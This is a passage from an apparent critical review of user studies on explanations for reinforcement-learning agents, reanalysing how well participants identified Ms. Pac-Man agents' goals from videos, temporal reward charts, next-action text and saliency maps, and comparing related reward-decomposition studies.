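Participants identified the goal 53.0 per cent of the time with the videos, 34.9 per cent with the reward summaries, 28.7 per cent with the next action and 22.5 per cent with the SARFA maps. The published counts show how many answers were correct for each goal, out of about 100:

| Goal | Video | Reward summary | Next action | SARFA map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
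| Eat dots | 41 | 31 | 25 | 27 |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | 69 | 31 | 18 | 21 |
| Survive | 58 | 27 | 46 | 27 |
| Lose a life | 45 | 51 | 26 | 16 |
| All four | 213 | 140 | 115 | 91 |

The reward summary's lead over the next action comes entirely from the agent that tries to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards. Across the other three goals, people gave 89 correct answers with each explanation, or about 30 per cent.

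The 30 per cent accuracy does not show that participants could tell these three goals apart. Anyone who noticed that the rewards were positive could rule out losing a life and guess among the other three, which would give 33 per cent. Participants chose losing a life in only 24 of the 299 answers about these agents, and 89 of the other 275 answers (32 per cent) were correct.

Participants therefore seem to have learned little except the sign of the rewards, and they often missed even that. Someone who always noticed the sign and otherwise guessed would have been right half the time overall. An ordinary Q-value also has a sign, which would be negative only for the agent that tries to lose a life, so the study provides no evidence that splitting the Q-value by time helped participants.

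The timing of the predicted rewards should have helped participants tell the agents apart. Over 40 steps, the agent that eats dots should predict 13 to 20 separate rewards, the agent that eats energy pills and ghosts only one or two, and the surviving agent the same small reward on every step. Yet participants mistook the surviving agent for the one that eats dots 42 times and identified it correctly only 27 times.

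Towers thinks most participants lacked the technical knowledge to connect the frequency and size of the rewards with a goal. This is plausible, and several participants said they couldn't read the charts. However, the 39 participants who had studied or implemented AI were right 33.0 per cent of the time, compared with 36.2 per cent for the rest. These figures combine all four explanations, so the participants with AI experience may still have done better on the charts alone. Inaccurate reward vectors or misleading summaries could also have caused the confusion.

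An expert's score would help decide between these possibilities, because someone who understands reward vectors should do well if the vectors and summaries are good. The caption of Towers's accuracy table mentions an expert user, but the table contains no score for one.

Participants scored highly on the surviving agent with the next-action descriptions because they favoured "survive" as an answer whichever agent they saw, choosing it 144 times out of 400. With the SARFA maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that this is because different features are important to people and to networks. But the pattern for SARFA may be due to chance, since a chi-squared test on the published counts shows no clear relation between the answers and the agents' goals for either explanation (p is about 0.2 for both).

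The videos were the most useful explanation for this task. With them, 44 participants got at least three of the four questions right, compared with 9 for the reward summaries and about 5 expected from guessing. But a person who watches Ms. Pac-Man chase blue ghosts can recognise the goal without learning anything about the network's predictions. Videos would not have helped in the hint-pixel experiment, where two groups of agents played alike but relied on different parts of the screen. The study also had no group that watched ordinary play from the current screen, so it can't show whether finding similar past situations made the videos more useful.

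### Ratings and confidence

Participants rated each kind of explanation from 1 to 5 after using it:

| Explanation | Accuracy | Confidence | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |
| Reward summary | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |

The reward summaries came second for accuracy and last on every rating. Towers writes in the abstract of his thesis that participants in both of his surveys preferred temporal explanations, which describe the agent's future. In this survey, participants preferred the videos but not the reward summaries. His earlier survey compared videos with saliency maps, so it isn't evidence that people like reward vectors either.

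Participants also stated their confidence in each answer. About 38 per cent of the 859 answers they marked "confident" or "very confident" were correct. Excluding the videos, 29 per cent were correct. For the next-action descriptions, only 21 per cent of "very confident" answers were correct, which is below chance, although there were just 48 of them. Confidence indicated accuracy mainly for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones. For the reward summaries, it rose from 31 to 35 per cent.

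People who were more confident on average were only slightly more accurate. The correlation was 0.159, so differences in confidence account for about 2.5 per cent of the variation in accuracy. This may be partly because the test was short. On 16 questions, a participant with a true accuracy of 35 per cent would typically score up to 12 percentage points higher or lower by luck, which would make any real relationship look weaker. If they repeated the survey, Towers and colleagues would ask more questions per explanation and add checks that participants were paying attention.

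### Explanations by reward type

Two other studies tested explanations that divide a Q-value by type of reward. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people with no background in AI watch an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 points in the game, the agent had to choose one of four objects to attack. It had separate Q-values for six types of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. Participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw the actual choice with bars for the six reward types, saliency maps, both or neither. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

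Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Each group had only about 31 people, so this comparison could have missed a benefit from the bars or maps alone. When the researchers compared everyone who saw bars with everyone who didn't, the bars had a significant benefit (p = 0.012). The same comparison for the maps was less conclusive (p = 0.086).

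The bars also helped some people find a real flaw in the agent's predictions. The agent predicted large penalties for damaging friendly forts, even when it was attacking an enemy and would go on to avoid the friendly forts. It had learned to do this because its training algorithm included the penalties from random exploratory attacks, which stopped once training ended. Eight participants noticed that the predicted penalties were exaggerated, and all eight had seen the bars. Roughly half the participants saw the bars, so if the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight had seen them would be about 1 in 256. The researchers picked this result out from 18 categories after reading the answers, so it should be confirmed in a new study. Towers and colleagues hope TRD will support this kind of debugging.

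Understanding the agent better didn't consistently help people predict its next move. At three of the 14 points, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. The group without explanations could succeed with a simple rule, such as expecting an attack on the enemy with the least health, while some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

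This is a concern for explanations that split rewards by time. The strategy game had four actions and six reward types, so there were 24 bars at each decision. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a TRD agent with nine actions and *N* = 40 would predict 369 rewards, each of which could have its own saliency map. Someone would have to select a few to show a user.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran two studies, one with agents that drive on a highway (127 participants after screening) and one with agents that play *Ms. Pac-Man* (159 participants). Participants judged which of two rewards an agent valued more, such as driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane, or whether it valued them equally. Some participants saw bars showing the agent's predicted reward of each type, and others saw short videos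 without bars. The moments shown came from either a random sample or HIGHLIGHTS, which selects moments where the agent's choice matters most.

Participants who saw bars were more accurate in both games, most clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man* (p < 0.001). One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, so its priorities were fairly close. Participants judged these priorities correctly 18 per cent of the time with videos of random moments, 44 per cent with bars for random moments, and 55 per cent with bars for the moments that HIGHLIGHTS selected. Overall, though, adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference.

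The bars had an advantage in this task because they were labeled with the same rewards that appeared in the questions. A participant who had to compare normal pills with power pills could look for the larger bar. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. The TRD charts had no such labels, so participants had to infer the source of a reward from its timing. Towers proposes splitting rewards by both time and type, which would add the labels but also multiply the number of bars.

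### Objective and self-reported measures

Towers and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't judge how effective an explanation is by how people rate it. They cite a review in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a user study. They also draw on a 2025 paper by Gyevnar and Towers, which recommends objective measures, such as whether people can act on an explanation or use it to answer a question. When the question has a known answer, researchers can detect an explanation that makes people confident in a wrong answer. Satisfaction ratings don't reveal this problem and may even favour such an explanation.

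Other studies also found that explanations can improve participants' performance without improving their ratings. Septon and colleagues found that bars improved accuracy compared with videos but didn't make participants more confident or satisfied. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, tested counterfactual images, which alter a *Ms. Pac-Man* screen slightly so that the agent should choose a different action. Participants had to identify the object that mattered most to each of three agents. Those who saw the new images averaged 1.65 out of 3, compared with 0.8 for those who saw no images, but were no more satisfied. Participants who saw images from an older method averaged 1.18 but were significantly less satisfied than those who saw no explanation.

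Septon and colleagues found that the bars significantly improved performance, and Huber and colleagues found the same for the new counterfactual images. Towers and colleagues therefore overstate the results when they write that participants in all three studies performed poorly despite high confidence. The studies agree only that people's ratings don't reliably show how well they perform.

An objective score also depends on the task. Participants who saw counterfactual images identified the important objects more accurately, but they were no better at choosing which agent would survive longer or score more points. Huber and colleagues compare their participants' score, 50 per cent of the maximum, with 37 per cent in an earlier study of saliency maps and 60 per cent for the bars by reward type. The tasks differed, so these percentages can't be used to rank the methods. Septon and colleagues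 offered three answers, so guessing would be right a third of the time. In the task with counterfactual images, participants could pick one or two of six objects, and a random selection would be right only about 10 per cent of the time.

Participants' good performance doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, either. When Huber and colleagues fed their altered *Ms. Pac-Man* screens back to the agents, only 46 to 59 per cent of the screens produced the intended action, yet the images still helped participants identify what mattered to each agent. Similarly, a participant could recognise a TRD agent's goal from a chart that put every reward at the wrong step, as long as the signs and spacing were right. User studies therefore can't replace the accuracy and intervention tests.

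Goal identification is also a somewhat artificial form of debugging. Developers normally know the reward function because they wrote it, and they don't have four possible answers to choose from. They are more likely to ask why the agent made a particular mistake or whether it has found an unintended way to earn rewards. Ratings are still useful because people may not use an explanation they find confusing, even if it would help them.

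### Testing feature maps and action effects with people

Towers and colleagues tested only the list of predicted rewards for the agent's chosen action. They did not test temporal feature importance, because the SARFA maps concerned the choice of the next action, not the reward predicted for a particular step. They also did not test action effects, because participants never compared the reward vectors of two actions.

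The other two studies tested the nearest equivalents, though neither split the predictions by time. Anderson and colleagues made separate saliency maps for each type of reward, so participants could see which objects influenced that part of the Q-value. They scaled each type's maps separately, so brightness isn't comparable between types. In the highway study, Septon and colleagues showed the bars for all five actions, so participants could compare the chosen action with the alternatives.

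Researchers could test both kinds of TRD explanation with questions that have known answers. For action effects, participants could see the charts for two actions and judge which one would bring a reward sooner and whether the total reward over 40 steps would differ. Researchers could check these judgments against rollouts. For feature maps, participants could judge whether moving the ball or removing some bricks would change the prediction of a distant reward more, and researchers could check this against the network's output for the edited screens.

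Such a study would need one comparison group that saw only the game screen and another that saw the same charts or maps with their time steps shuffled. If people did as well with shuffled time steps as with the real ones, the timing information wouldn't be helping them. The participants should include people who know reinforcement learning, because Towers designed the original charts, feature maps and action comparisons for them and added the text summaries for everyone else.
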